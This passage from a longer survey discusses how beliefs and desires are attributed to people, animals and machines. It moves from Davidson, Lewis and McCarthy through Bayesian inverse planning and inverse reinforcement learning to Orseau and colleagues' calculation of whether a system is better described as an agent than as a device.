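From 1980, Davidson combined this approach with decision theory. His interpreter first finds out which of two sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, without knowing what either means. Jeffrey's theory suits this evidence because it ranks propositions and needs no separate list of acts and prizes. But the interpreter must know which sentences are compounds of others to apply the theory. Davidson argued that the pattern of preferences would reveal a connective meaning "not both", from which one can define "not", "and" and "or". The interpreter could then assign a credence and a value to each sentence, and use them to work out what the sentences mean.

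Like Dennett, Davidson held that attributing attitudes to a creature requires treating it as largely rational, and that a fully informed interpreter could discover everything there is to a person's attitudes. He also accepted that different interpretations may serve equally well, and compared them to temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But he denied that creatures without language have beliefs, which rules out Dennett's examples of the mouse and the chess computer. And he held that beliefs and desires cause actions, which is a stronger claim than saying that we can predict actions well by attributing beliefs and desires.

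In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Lewis proposed several constraints and held that Karl's attitudes are the ones that best satisfy them, whether or not anyone interprets him.

Under Lewis's principle of charity, which differs from Davidson's, Karl should believe what we would have believed with his evidence and upbringing, and want what we would have wanted after a life like his. If his friends have lied to him all week, the principle leads us to attribute false beliefs to him. The principle is very close to Dennett's rule that a system believes what it ought to believe in its circumstances. Lewis also required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. He spelled this out using decision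 theory, which he regarded as a systematic statement of what people ordinarily assume about one another. His other principles link Karl's attitudes to what Karl says.

Unlike Dennett, Lewis did not accept ties between interpretations. He thought two perfect solutions would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. Lewis also assumed that Karl is a person. His constraints help choose among attributions to Karl, but they provide no test for whether to attribute anything to a lectern.

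### Zynda's rival numbers

Lyle Zynda (2000) argued that the probability function fitting Ruth's preferences is unique only if one also insists on the usual formula for expected utility, so its uniqueness doesn't show that it gives her actual credences. He constructed another set of credences by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1, so that they run from 1 to 10. To value an option with these numbers, one multiplies the utility of each possible result by its new credence, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the differences. The table applies both methods to Ruth.

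| | Usual numbers | Zynda's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| Credence in no rain | 0.75 | 7.75 |
| Value of the bet on rain | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Value of the teapot | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Zynda's method multiplies the value of every option by nine, so it never changes Ruth's preferences. But the credences it assigns are not probabilities, since those for rain and no rain add up to 11. Ramsey could not have arrived at them because his definition presupposes that credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, as the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy point out.

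Alan Hájek replied that probabilities are by definition numbers that obey the standard axioms, and that Zynda's numbers do not. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* rejects this reply. It argues that a credence is a psychological state, not a number, so two sets of numbers may describe the same state, much as 20°C and 68°F describe the same warmth. On this view, Zynda's numbers are an unfamiliar notation for ordinary credences. The paper also constructs credences by raising 10 to the power of each probability. These must be multiplied where the usual formula adds, but the paper treats them as another change of notation.

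It does not extend this treatment to every rival. Suppose Ruth's credence in rain is 1/2, and everything is worth half its usual value to her if it rains and one and a half times its usual value if it stays dry. The bet on rain is then worth 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25. The teapot is worth 0.125 in the rain and 0.375 in the dry, so it also averages 0.25. This description fits all her preferences, but under it she is undecided about the weather, whereas under the usual one she is fairly confident that it will stay dry. Only a constructivist, who holds that credences are only a way of summarising preferences, can say that the two descriptions are equivalent.

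Ruth's preferences cannot settle which description is right. Savage excludes this rival by assuming that the value of a prize does not depend on the weather, but that is an assumption about Ruth's desires. Lewis could appeal to her evidence. If she has just read a forecast giving a 25 per cent chance of rain, both charity and Dennett's rule about what a system ought to believe favour a credence of 1/4. *Measurement of Subjective Probability* describes another approach, which measures beliefs without using preferences, by their relations to one another, such as being more confident of one thing than of another.

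### McCarthy's criteria for a good ascription

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called it *legitimate* to ascribe a belief to a machine when the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is *useful* when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs to simple thermostats was legitimate but not very useful, since people understand thermostats well without mentioning beliefs.

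McCarthy gave reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when its full text is available. Its state at any moment is usually hidden, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs can also help with repairs. When a time-sharing computer refuses to run a user's program, it may believe that the user has used up their quota, has just had a turn or does not want to run anything. A technician can often test these possibilities while knowing little about how the system works inside. McCarthy had used the same approach at home when his upstairs rooms got too hot. He considered whether a thermostat had a false belief, but found that the controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water and "couldn't" because a valve was stuck.

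Twelve years before Dennett used Conway's Game of Life, McCarthy imagined intelligent robots living on its grid. The robots know their world's rule and exact starting position, which is all that Nozick's Martians would need. But they cannot predict one another by simulation, because their simulations run more slowly than the world. No general shortcut is possible either, since a robot that had one could predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy expected that the robots would need to attribute beliefs and goals to their neighbours to predict them. His argument is strongest for predictors who live in the world they are predicting, and the same limit may not apply to Nozick's Martians, who watch from outside.

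These reasons explain why someone might ascribe beliefs, but not which beliefs they should ascribe. McCarthy thought this distinction was the main difference between his paper and *Intentional Systems*, with which he largely agreed. He suspected that Dennett had credited chess programs with too much. The programs of the time had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, which accounted for many of their weaknesses. None could represent the thought that Black has a backward pawn that White might put under pressure.

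To assess such claims, McCarthy supposed that the theorist writes down a complete scheme specifying which sentences a given machine believes in each of its states. The sentences are in the theorist's language, and the machine need not contain anything like them. He thought no direct definition of belief could yield the right scheme for every machine, so he proposed a *second-order* definition, which sets standards for judging whole schemes.

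By these standards, the believed sentences should include their own obvious consequences and be as consistent as possible. They should change for good reason, such as a new observation or inference. If the scheme also includes goals, the machine should do what it believes will achieve them, and the more of its behaviour this explains, the better. The machine should usually believe what it says, unless the theorist thinks it is lying. If two schemes explain everything equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better.

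The last standard gives no reason to attribute beliefs to Dennett's lectern, because a scheme without beliefs accounts for an object that never changes. McCarthy makes the same point about stones. Unlike Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern, this standard does not depend on what observers could already predict. But it requires a judgement about which scheme is more economical, and McCarthy offers a measure of economy only for the simple case in which one scheme includes all of another's beliefs.

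Several schemes might meet the standards equally well. McCarthy proposed that a machine believes only what all the reasonably good schemes agree on, but he did not expect them to differ much. He compared the task to breaking a cipher, where a second solution almost never turns up unless the message is very short. A thermostat's behavior is so simple that, like a very short message, it allows more than one solution. McCarthy's simplest scheme for a thermostat includes only the beliefs that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. Another includes a belief about the actual temperature and one about what the temperature should be. He could not say which was better.

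McCarthy's criteria refer to a machine's internal states as well as its behaviour. If someone cuts the wires between a thermostat and its furnace, the thermostat can no longer turn the furnace on. McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows the room is cold, because saying so would help a person repair it. Dennett's test gives less support for saying this, since the belief no longer predicts what happens to the heating.

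### Knowledge without a mechanism

Allen Newell, another founder of the field, proposed in *The Knowledge Level* (1982) that people can describe a computer at a level above its program. Engineers already described computers as circuits, as logic gates and as programs, and could usually work at one level while ignoring those below. A knowledge-level description consists of the system's goals, the actions it can take and what it knows. The system's behaviour follows a single law, which Newell called the principle of rationality, by which it selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

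Newell recognised that this was close to Dennett's intentional stance. His law is more definite than Dennett's advice to expect whatever is rational, but it leaves many cases undecided. If two actions would reach the same goal, or different goals, the law alone does not determine which one the system will take. Newell accepted that descriptions at this level would often be incomplete. He also defined knowledge as whatever one must ascribe to a system to derive its behaviour from its goals using the law, so his theory provides no separate way to check what a system knows.

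Computer scientists found such a check in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. Stanley Rosenschein applied it to machines in the 1980s, as did Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses. They defined a machine's knowledge in terms of its *local state*, which is everything about its own condition at a given moment. The machine knows something if it is true in every situation in which the machine could be in that state. *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1995) illustrates the definition with a robot searching for a can that is in one of three places, A, B or C. If its position sensor never errs, the robot knows its own position, because it could not get the same reading anywhere else. It does not know where the can is until it sees the can, because until then its state would be the same wherever the can was.

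The definition makes no reference to behaviour, and a theorist can apply it precisely after listing the possible situations. But it attributes knowledge very freely. If a stone under an awning could only be warm because someone had lit a fire nearby, then by this definition a warm stone knows that there has been a fire. The definition also makes a machine know every logical consequence of what it knows, so a computer that knows the rules of chess would know whether perfect play leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. The attributions also depend heavily on which situations the theorist lists. If the list includes a single situation in which the robot's sensor fails, the robot may no longer know where it is. Finally, because whatever a machine knows is true, the definition cannot attribute the false beliefs that explain much behaviour.

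### Ascribing beliefs from a robot's path

Brafman and Tennenholtz added beliefs to this framework. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (1994), they argued that a model of an agent's mental state is often easier to build than a model of its program or its physical parts. In their model, the agent's knowledge rules out some situations, and the agent treats only some of the rest as plausible. It believes whatever is true in all the plausible situations. These beliefs can be false, because the real situation may not be one the agent treats as plausible.

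To infer the beliefs, the observer needs to know what the agent wants and its *decision criterion*, its rule for choosing under uncertainty. *Maximin*, for example, selects the option with the best worst case. The observer then looks for a set of plausible situations that would make the agent's actual behaviour the best available under the agent's criterion. Brafman and Tennenholtz give their robot a utility of 30 minus the number of metres it travels to reach the can. Position A is about 11 metres from the start, and B is about 4 metres from A. If the robot plans to try A and then B, the plan is worth 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B, so its maximin value is 15.

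Suppose the robot sets off on a path between A and B. If it thought the can could only be in one of those places, it would head straight there, and if it considered all three places plausible, it would take a more central path. The observer concludes that the robot considers A and B plausible but not C. The observer can then predict that the robot will keep going until it is within two metres, where it can recognise a can, and that it will turn towards B if it sees the can there.

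The decision criterion can change which beliefs the observer ascribes. Suppose a man leaves home without an umbrella. His utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for using an umbrella in the rain, 8 for carrying one needlessly, and 10 for walking in dry weather without one. If he follows maximin, he cannot consider rain plausible, because taking the umbrella would then have had the better worst case. If he compares only the best cases, he may well consider rain plausible, since leaving the umbrella has a best case of 10 and taking it has a best case of 8.

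Predicting later actions also requires a rule for how beliefs change. Brafman and Tennenholtz suppose that when an agent gets new information, it drops the plausible situations that the information excludes and keeps the rest. If the information excludes all of them, the rule doesn't restrict what the agent believes next. They proved that if an agent forgets nothing and obeys Savage's sure-thing principle, and an observer can ascribe beliefs to it at the start and after each such surprise, then the observer can ascribe beliefs that follow this rule throughout. The rule therefore adds little to what the observer must already assume, but for the same reason its success is not evidence that the robot's beliefs really change in this way.

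Their algorithm returns the ascription that makes the fewest assumptions, leaving as many situations plausible as the behaviour allows. This is similar to McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs, since an agent that considers more situations plausible believes less. They also looked for general conditions under which their models apply. *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (1996) proves a representation theorem for maximin, using two axioms to characterise the choices that fit the rule. *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (1997) describes a class of "goal-seeking" agents that an observer can model as having beliefs and preferences, and proposes two criteria for choosing between models that fit the same behaviour.

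Brafman and Tennenholtz state the connection between belief and action more exactly than Dennett does, and they need far less evidence than Ramsey. They do this by leaving out degrees of belief and requiring the observer to supply the goal and the decision criterion. They justify looking for a goal in a machine by pointing out that people design machines for a purpose, much as Dennett appeals to natural selection in the case of animals.

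Their method can also fail to find any beliefs, whereas a method that searches for the best-fitting goal always returns one. If the robot drove away from all three positions before seeing the can, the algorithm would stop without an answer, because no belief about the can's location would make driving away a good way to reach it. The observer could then conclude that the robot was not following the assumed rule for finding the can, but the robot might still be an agent heading to its charger.

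## Inferring which beliefs and desires an agent has

Brafman and Tennenholtz's observer must already know what the robot wants, and cannot infer its beliefs if none would make the robot's path optimal. Psychologists who study how people understand one another needed a method that could infer beliefs and desires together and allow for some mistakes by the agent. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2005) proposed *inverse planning*, which they presented as a computational model of reasoning from Dennett's intentional stance.

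Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns round and runs the other way. She may have remembered something she left behind, or seen someone she wants to avoid. They call the problem of inferring beliefs and desires from actions "highly underconstrained", because many combinations usually fit the same behaviour. They compare it to vision. A graphics program computes an image from a scene, and a viewer has to work back from the image to the scene. Similarly, a planner computes actions from beliefs and desires, and an observer has to work back from the actions.

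The observer does this with Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every combination on their list, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The last term is the prior. To find the likelihood, the observer works out how an approximately rational agent with those beliefs and desires would plan, and how probable the observed actions would then be. This step relies on Dennett's assumption of rationality. That assumption also lets the observer predict what the agent will do if someone builds a wall across its path, which they could not do if they had only learned which movements usually go with which goals.

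### The softmax rule

Baker and colleagues allow for mistakes with the *softmax* rule, under which better actions are more probable but no available action has zero probability:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is its expected utility minus any disutility from taking it. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses the action with the highest value. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing that action. In the earlier example, going to the kitchen was worth 7 to the dog and going to the garden was worth 4. The dog chooses the kitchen with probability 0.82 if β is 0.5, and 0.998 if β is 2.

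Orseau and colleagues' error rate ε does not depend on how much utility a mistake loses, whereas under softmax, mistakes that lose more utility are rarer. If the kitchen were worth only 4.5, the dog with β = 0.5 would choose it with probability 0.56. Doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so a value of β means little until someone fixes the unit of utility, for instance by setting the utility lost per step to 1. The softmax rule also assumes that all mistakes are random noise.

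Suppose the dog goes to the garden. The observer sets β at 0.5 and considers two possible beliefs and two possible desires, with all four combinations equally probable beforehand. Food is still worth 10 to the dog.

| Dog's probability of food in the kitchen | Utility of a run | Probability of going to the garden | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
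| 0.2 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The observer now assigns a probability of 0.68 to the hypothesis that the dog doubts there is food in the kitchen. This rises to 0.80 if they learn that a run is worth only 4 to the dog, and falls to 0.60 if they learn that it is worth 8, because the desire then explains more of the behaviour. Ramsey separated belief from desire by offering Ruth carefully chosen bets. An observer using inverse planning usually can't do that, so they have to wait for the agent to do something that helps to separate the two.

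### Goals in a maze

Infants seem to expect efficient behaviour too. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed infants a circle jumping over an obstacle to reach another object. When the experimenters moved the obstacle out of the way, the infants looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight across, which suggests the jump surprised them. Infants who had watched the same jumps with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at the jump and the straight path. Gergely and Csibra described the infants as more or less deducing the goal. Baker and colleagues thought people must be weighing probabilities, because there is too much uncertainty for deduction to work.

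The researchers tested the model against ratings from sixteen adults, who watched an animated mouse run to a piece of cheese four times from different starting points. In one condition the mouse always took a fairly direct route, and in the other it always ran first to an unmarked point in the middle of the box. The first run was the same in both conditions. After that run, both groups' ratings favoured a direct route for the next one, but people who kept seeing the detour became more confident with each run that the mouse would make it again. The model shows the same pattern, because its prior favours simple goals and each detour is more probable if the mouse wants to pass through that point. This was a weak quantitative test, because it used only eight average ratings and the researchers fitted a curve to convert the model's odds into ratings.

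*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) developed the approach much further. Baker's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), describes three experiments in which people watched a dot move around a simple maze. In the first, sixteen people saw the dot move towards one of three marked goals, past a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another sixteen saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, twenty-three people saw several complete paths and predicted the next one.

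Baker compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple rule based only on the dot's latest move. He fitted each model's parameters to some of the animations and tested the model on the rest. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
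| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best model. It failed mainly when the dot had gone around a wall with a gap in it and the dot's latest move pointed equally towards goals A and B. The gap was on the shortest path to B, so a dot heading for B should have used it. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, which the rule cannot explain because it ignores the dot's earlier path.

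No single version of the model was best in every experiment. Baker also calculated how probable the dots' paths were under each version, without using people's ratings. In every experiment, the version that best explained the paths also best matched people's judgements, so it could have been chosen without seeing the ratings.

The best-fitting β also varied between experiments. It was 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker fitted it to people's judgements, so it reflects how erratic they expected the dots to be, or how unsure they were of their answers. In the second experiment, he told participants that scientists did not know how the dots, which were supposed to be aliens, decided where to go. He thinks this may have led people to expect noisier behaviour.

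### Beliefs at the food trucks

In the maze studies, the agent always knows where everything is, so the observer infers only its goal. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extends the inference to beliefs by modelling the agent as planning in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

A student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck. They inferred both a desire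 for something that never appeared and a false belief about where it was.

For a single step, the model works as follows:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The first factor on the right is the softmax rule applied to the student's plan. The second describes how he updates his belief by Bayes' rule, and the third describes what he can see from where he stands. The last is a roughly uniform prior over his initial beliefs and how much he likes each truck.

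Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs would be little help in working out what the student believes about the hidden parking spot, because the student has no evidence about it when he sets out. Dennett would need a separate explanation for the false belief. Baker and colleagues can infer this belief because it makes the walk worthwhile, even without knowing how the student came to hold it. But once the student looks round the corner, their model follows Dennett's rule and assigns him the beliefs that someone with his earlier beliefs ought to have after seeing what he sees.

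Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. A second experiment used ratings from 176 people, who could not see where three food carts were and had to infer their locations from the agent's path. The observers knew that the agent liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A or B might be closed. If he looked north, went to look west and then returned north to eat, most people inferred that B was in the north and that A was in the west but closed.

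The researchers compared the full model with two reduced versions and a set of rules based on movement. The table gives correlations with people's average ratings, again for scenarios not used in fitting.

| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
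| Movement rules | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Neither reduced version could explain the belief ratings, and both did worse than the full model on desires. This supports the claim that people infer beliefs and desires together. The movement rules matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but they used ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second. They did much worse on everything else.

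The full model's high correlation for desires comes mostly from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within each type, its predictions about desires were almost unrelated to people's ratings. The researchers left out five of the 78 scenarios because the agent's path did not fit the assumption of rational agency, so the results do not show how people interpret behaviour that looks irrational.

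*Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) raises the broader concern that researchers designed such models for particular scenarios and often chose parameters to maximise the correlation. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) avoids building each model by hand by using a language model to list the possible goals, initial beliefs and costs from a description of the situation. The Bayesian inference can still consider only the listed possibilities.

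### Two kinds of degree

Inverse planning involves two easily confused kinds of probability, neither of which Dennett's intentional strategy uses. One is the student's degree of belief that the Mexican truck is behind the building, and the other is the observer's confidence about what the student believes. An observer might be sure that the student gives the truck a 0.6 probability of being there, or might think there is a 60 per cent chance that he is certain it is there and a 40 per cent chance that he is certain it is not. Baker and colleagues compared people's ratings with the average degree of belief their model attributed to the student, which is 0.6 in both cases.

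*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) applies the first kind to ordinary statements about belief by interpreting them in terms of the probability an agent gives to a sentence. But observers do not mention every belief they could confidently attribute. The student presumably also believes that the building is solid, but nobody would say so to explain his walk. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), people ranked belief statements by how likely they would be to attribute each belief. The best single predictor of the rankings was causal relevance, meaning how much the belief contributed to the agent's actions. Accuracy and informativeness predicted the rankings reasonably well only in combination.

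### What kind of mind it is

Baker told the people in his maze experiments that they were watching intelligent aliens. His models make the same assumption, so they would find a best-fitting goal even for a falling stone. He suggested removing the assumption by adding a higher level to the inference. The observer would first infer whether something is an intentional agent, an inanimate object, or an animate thing that does not act intentionally, and would consider particular goals only for intentional agents.

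Burger and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Mental inference*, studied a related question, which is how people work out what kind of mind something has. A newborn baby, a pet and a wild animal may differ in what they can represent, as well as in what they currently believe or want. Burger and Jara-Ettinger treat judging this as *Bayesian model selection*, in which each kind of mind is a different model of how behaviour arises:

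P(kind of mind | behaviour) ∝ P(kind of mind) × P(behaviour | kind of mind)

The last term is an average over all the mental states such a mind could be in, weighted by their probability. A more complex mind can produce more kinds of behaviour, but its probability is spread over all of them. In the food-truck example, a student who always knew where the trucks were would hardly ever walk past the Korean truck and then return to it. The student's path is therefore strong evidence that he can be mistaken. If he had gone straight to the Korean truck, an observer would have learned much less about whether he can be mistaken.

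Burger and Jara-Ettinger tested their model with short videos modeled on those of Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who in 1944 showed people moving geometric shapes that seemed to have intentions. Participants could accurately infer an agent's mental capacities after only a few seconds. Burger and Jara-Ettinger assume that the agent has a mind and ask what kind it is. In *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, Gao, Baker and colleagues model an earlier stage, in which vision searches a scene for movements that look goal-directed and selects some for closer interpretation. Orseau and colleagues compare agents with devices, which allows for the possibility that there is no agent at all.

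### Recovering an agent's actual goal

Computer scientists usually want to find out what an agent is trying to do, whether or not people would guess it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, they try to recover the reward function that explains an agent's behaviour in an MDP. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) describe the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and give algorithms for extracting one. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead calculate a posterior over reward functions.

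They illustrate the need for this with an agent that keeps returning to one state. Each time it acts there, it has a 40 per cent chance of staying and a 30 per cent chance of moving to each of two other states. It may want to be in the first state, or it may return because it can reach one of the others from there. A reward for being in any one of the three states would explain the policy.

Their likelihood has the same form as the softmax rule, with a parameter α in place of β. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves optimally, with later rewards counting for less. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, for a fully known optimal policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior that favours rewards close to zero. An algorithm that returns only one answer may therefore depend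 on an unstated prior.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using simulated agents that behaved well but not perfectly. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. They could check this because they had chosen the rewards themselves, whereas a dog's true rewards are unknown. Their method assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, and treats α, which represents how reliably the agent chooses good actions, as given. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both an agent's rewards and how rationally it pursues them.

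### A theory of observers

The "student" in the food-truck experiments was a triangle moving around a grid, in animations the researchers made by combining different layouts and routes. The triangle had no lunch preferences for people to get right or wrong, so a correlation of 0.91 shows only that the model attributed much the same desires to it as people did. In *Cognitive science*, a commentary on the study, Csibra (2017) credits the model with predicting the inferences people make about others' mental states. A model could do this perfectly even if all those inferences were false.

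Baker and colleagues accept that people might assume others act rationally even in situations where they do not. Their model could then correctly describe how observers reason while misdescribing the people being observed. They think the assumption of rationality is more likely to be accurate when someone is walking to find food, because people may plan such an ancient task efficiently.

If having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it, as interpretivists hold, the experiments might help to explain what a belief is by making precise how people interpret behaviour. But interpretivists need a separate argument that people's standards of interpretation determine what an agent believes. A representationalist could accept the same results and regard inverse planning as a good way to guess at the representations in someone's head.

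## Calculating whether a system is better described as an agent

Dennett left open how to compare a description of a system in terms of beliefs and desires with the best description that does not use them. Inverse planning does not make this comparison because it assumes that the system is an agent. To make the comparison, Orseau and colleagues turn both kinds of description into models that assign a probability to everything the system did, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

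### A mixture of devices and a mixture of goals

Their theory applies to any system that takes an input and returns an output at each step. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each output after each history of inputs and outputs. Such rules can describe any possible behavior, so an agent differs from a device only in how the observer arrives at the probabilities. To describe a system as an agent, the observer picks a utility function and a model of the environment, works out which actions have the highest expected utility, and assumes the system takes one of them except when it makes an error.

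The observer does not know in advance which device or which goal to consider, so Orseau and colleagues average over all the candidates:

P(outputs | device) = sum over devices d of w(d) × P(outputs | d)

P(outputs | agent) = sum over goals u of w(u) × P(outputs | near-optimal pursuit of u)

Each weight w is the prior probability of one candidate, and the weights in each sum add up to 1. This weighted average, called a *mixture*, predicts almost as well as its best member. For example, if the observer gives four goals equal weight, the mixture's code length exceeds the best goal's by at most ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

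Orseau and colleagues then give the two mixtures equal priors of 1/2, which cancel out in Bayes' rule:

P(agent | outputs) = P(outputs | agent) / [P(outputs | agent) + P(outputs | device)]

The posterior therefore depends only on the difference between two code lengths. A difference of 1 nat means odds of 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 7 nats means odds of about 1,100 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues present devices as the formal counterpart of Dennett's physical stance, and set the design stance aside. But a rule such as "turn right at a wall" doesn't describe what a system is made of, so it is closer to the design stance. In effect, they compare describing a system by a rule for reacting with describing it by a goal, and a system that only reacts may still be easier to describe by its goal. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can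 play at a high level by choosing a move directly from the position, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would require a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. They consider the thermostat a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

### Circles, balloons and walls

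To test the theory, Orseau and colleagues built a small grid world with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle could move up, down, left or right. They chose its moves themselves, so no one could determine whether it was an agent by examining its internal workings.

In this world, a device's move depends only on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. There are six kinds of cell and four moves, which makes 24 contexts. The device mixture starts by giving the four moves equal probability in every context, then updates these probabilities as the triangle moves. If the triangle has been in a context n times and made a certain move k of those times, the mixture gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. A move that the triangle always makes in some context has a probability of 1/4 at first, then 2/5, then 1/2. Suppose the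 triangle keeps going round a block of four squares. It meets only four contexts, each about six times in 25 steps, and the total code length is about 18.1 nats. Orseau and colleagues report 18.01 for their circling triangle.

An agent in this world wants to reach one of the four balloons. For each balloon, the observer works out the best moves from every square of the true map. The best moves from a square share the probability of a correct move equally, and the other moves share the probability of an error. The observer averages over every possible error rate. If the triangle makes 20 moves, each the only best move available, their code length is ln 21, or about 3 nats, under the right goal, compared with 27.7 nats if each move is guessed at random.

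The table gives the reported code lengths in nats. The odds follow from the differences between them.

| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took an inefficient route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
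| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

For circling and wall-following, the posteriors printed in the paper do not quite match these differences, but they also favour a device overwhelmingly.

Guessing at random gives a loss of ln 4 nats per move, or 34.7 nats for the 25 steps of circling. The agent mixture's loss was higher, so knowing about the balloons didn't help predict the circles. On the straight run, the agent description is better by only under 7 nats, because a triangle that mostly keeps going in the same direction is also fairly predictable as a device.

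The inefficient route took 66 steps, while the shortest took 36. If the triangle never bumped into a wall, 51 of its moves brought it closer to the balloon and 15 took it further away. An agent that errs on a bit less than a quarter of its moves is still much more predictable than one moving at random, whose route would take 91.5 nats to encode. The odds in favor of the agent description are also far higher than for the perfect run, because the longer route supplied more evidence, not because a clumsy agent is more of an agent than an efficient one.

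When the triangle moves at random, the method gives a posterior probability of 0.92 that it is a device, even though both mixtures predict its moves worse than guessing does. Guessing has a log loss of 138.6 nats over 100 moves, and both mixtures have a higher one. Orseau and colleagues say that random behaviour is hard to explain either way, but their formula cannot give that result because it assumes that everything is either a device or an agent. If we added "it moves at random" as a third hypothesis and gave all three equal priors, its posterior would be about 0.95, and the probability of a device would fall to 0.05. The device mixture does contain a device that moves at random, but its prior is spread over so many others that many moves are needed before that one dominates.

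### An agent that changes its mind

In another run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, turned round before reaching it, and went to the green one. No single goal explains this well. The agent mixture had a code length of 92.14 nats, compared with 64.49 for the device mixture, so the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device.

Baker and colleagues had found that people often think a moving dot has changed its goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore tried a mixture that allows for such changes. At step t, the agent drops its current goal for another with probability 1/(t + 1), so a change becomes less likely as the run goes on. If the agent never changes its goal, allowing for the possibility adds at most ln(t + 1) nats to the code length, which is 4.6 nats after 99 steps. For the run with two balloons, the code length fell from 92.14 to 30.30 nats, which raised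 the odds that the triangle is an agent to about 700 trillion to one.

The triangle's moves were the same in both calculations, and only the observer's idea of what an agent can do changed. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) makes the related point that this kind of test assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. The change in result would not trouble Orseau and colleagues, who call the probability subjective and expect it to depend on the observer's background knowledge. They think goal changes should count against agency only when they are frequent. But this does not settle whether the triangle *is* an agent, since the two calculations give different answers, each with overwhelming odds.

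### Four goals and a true map

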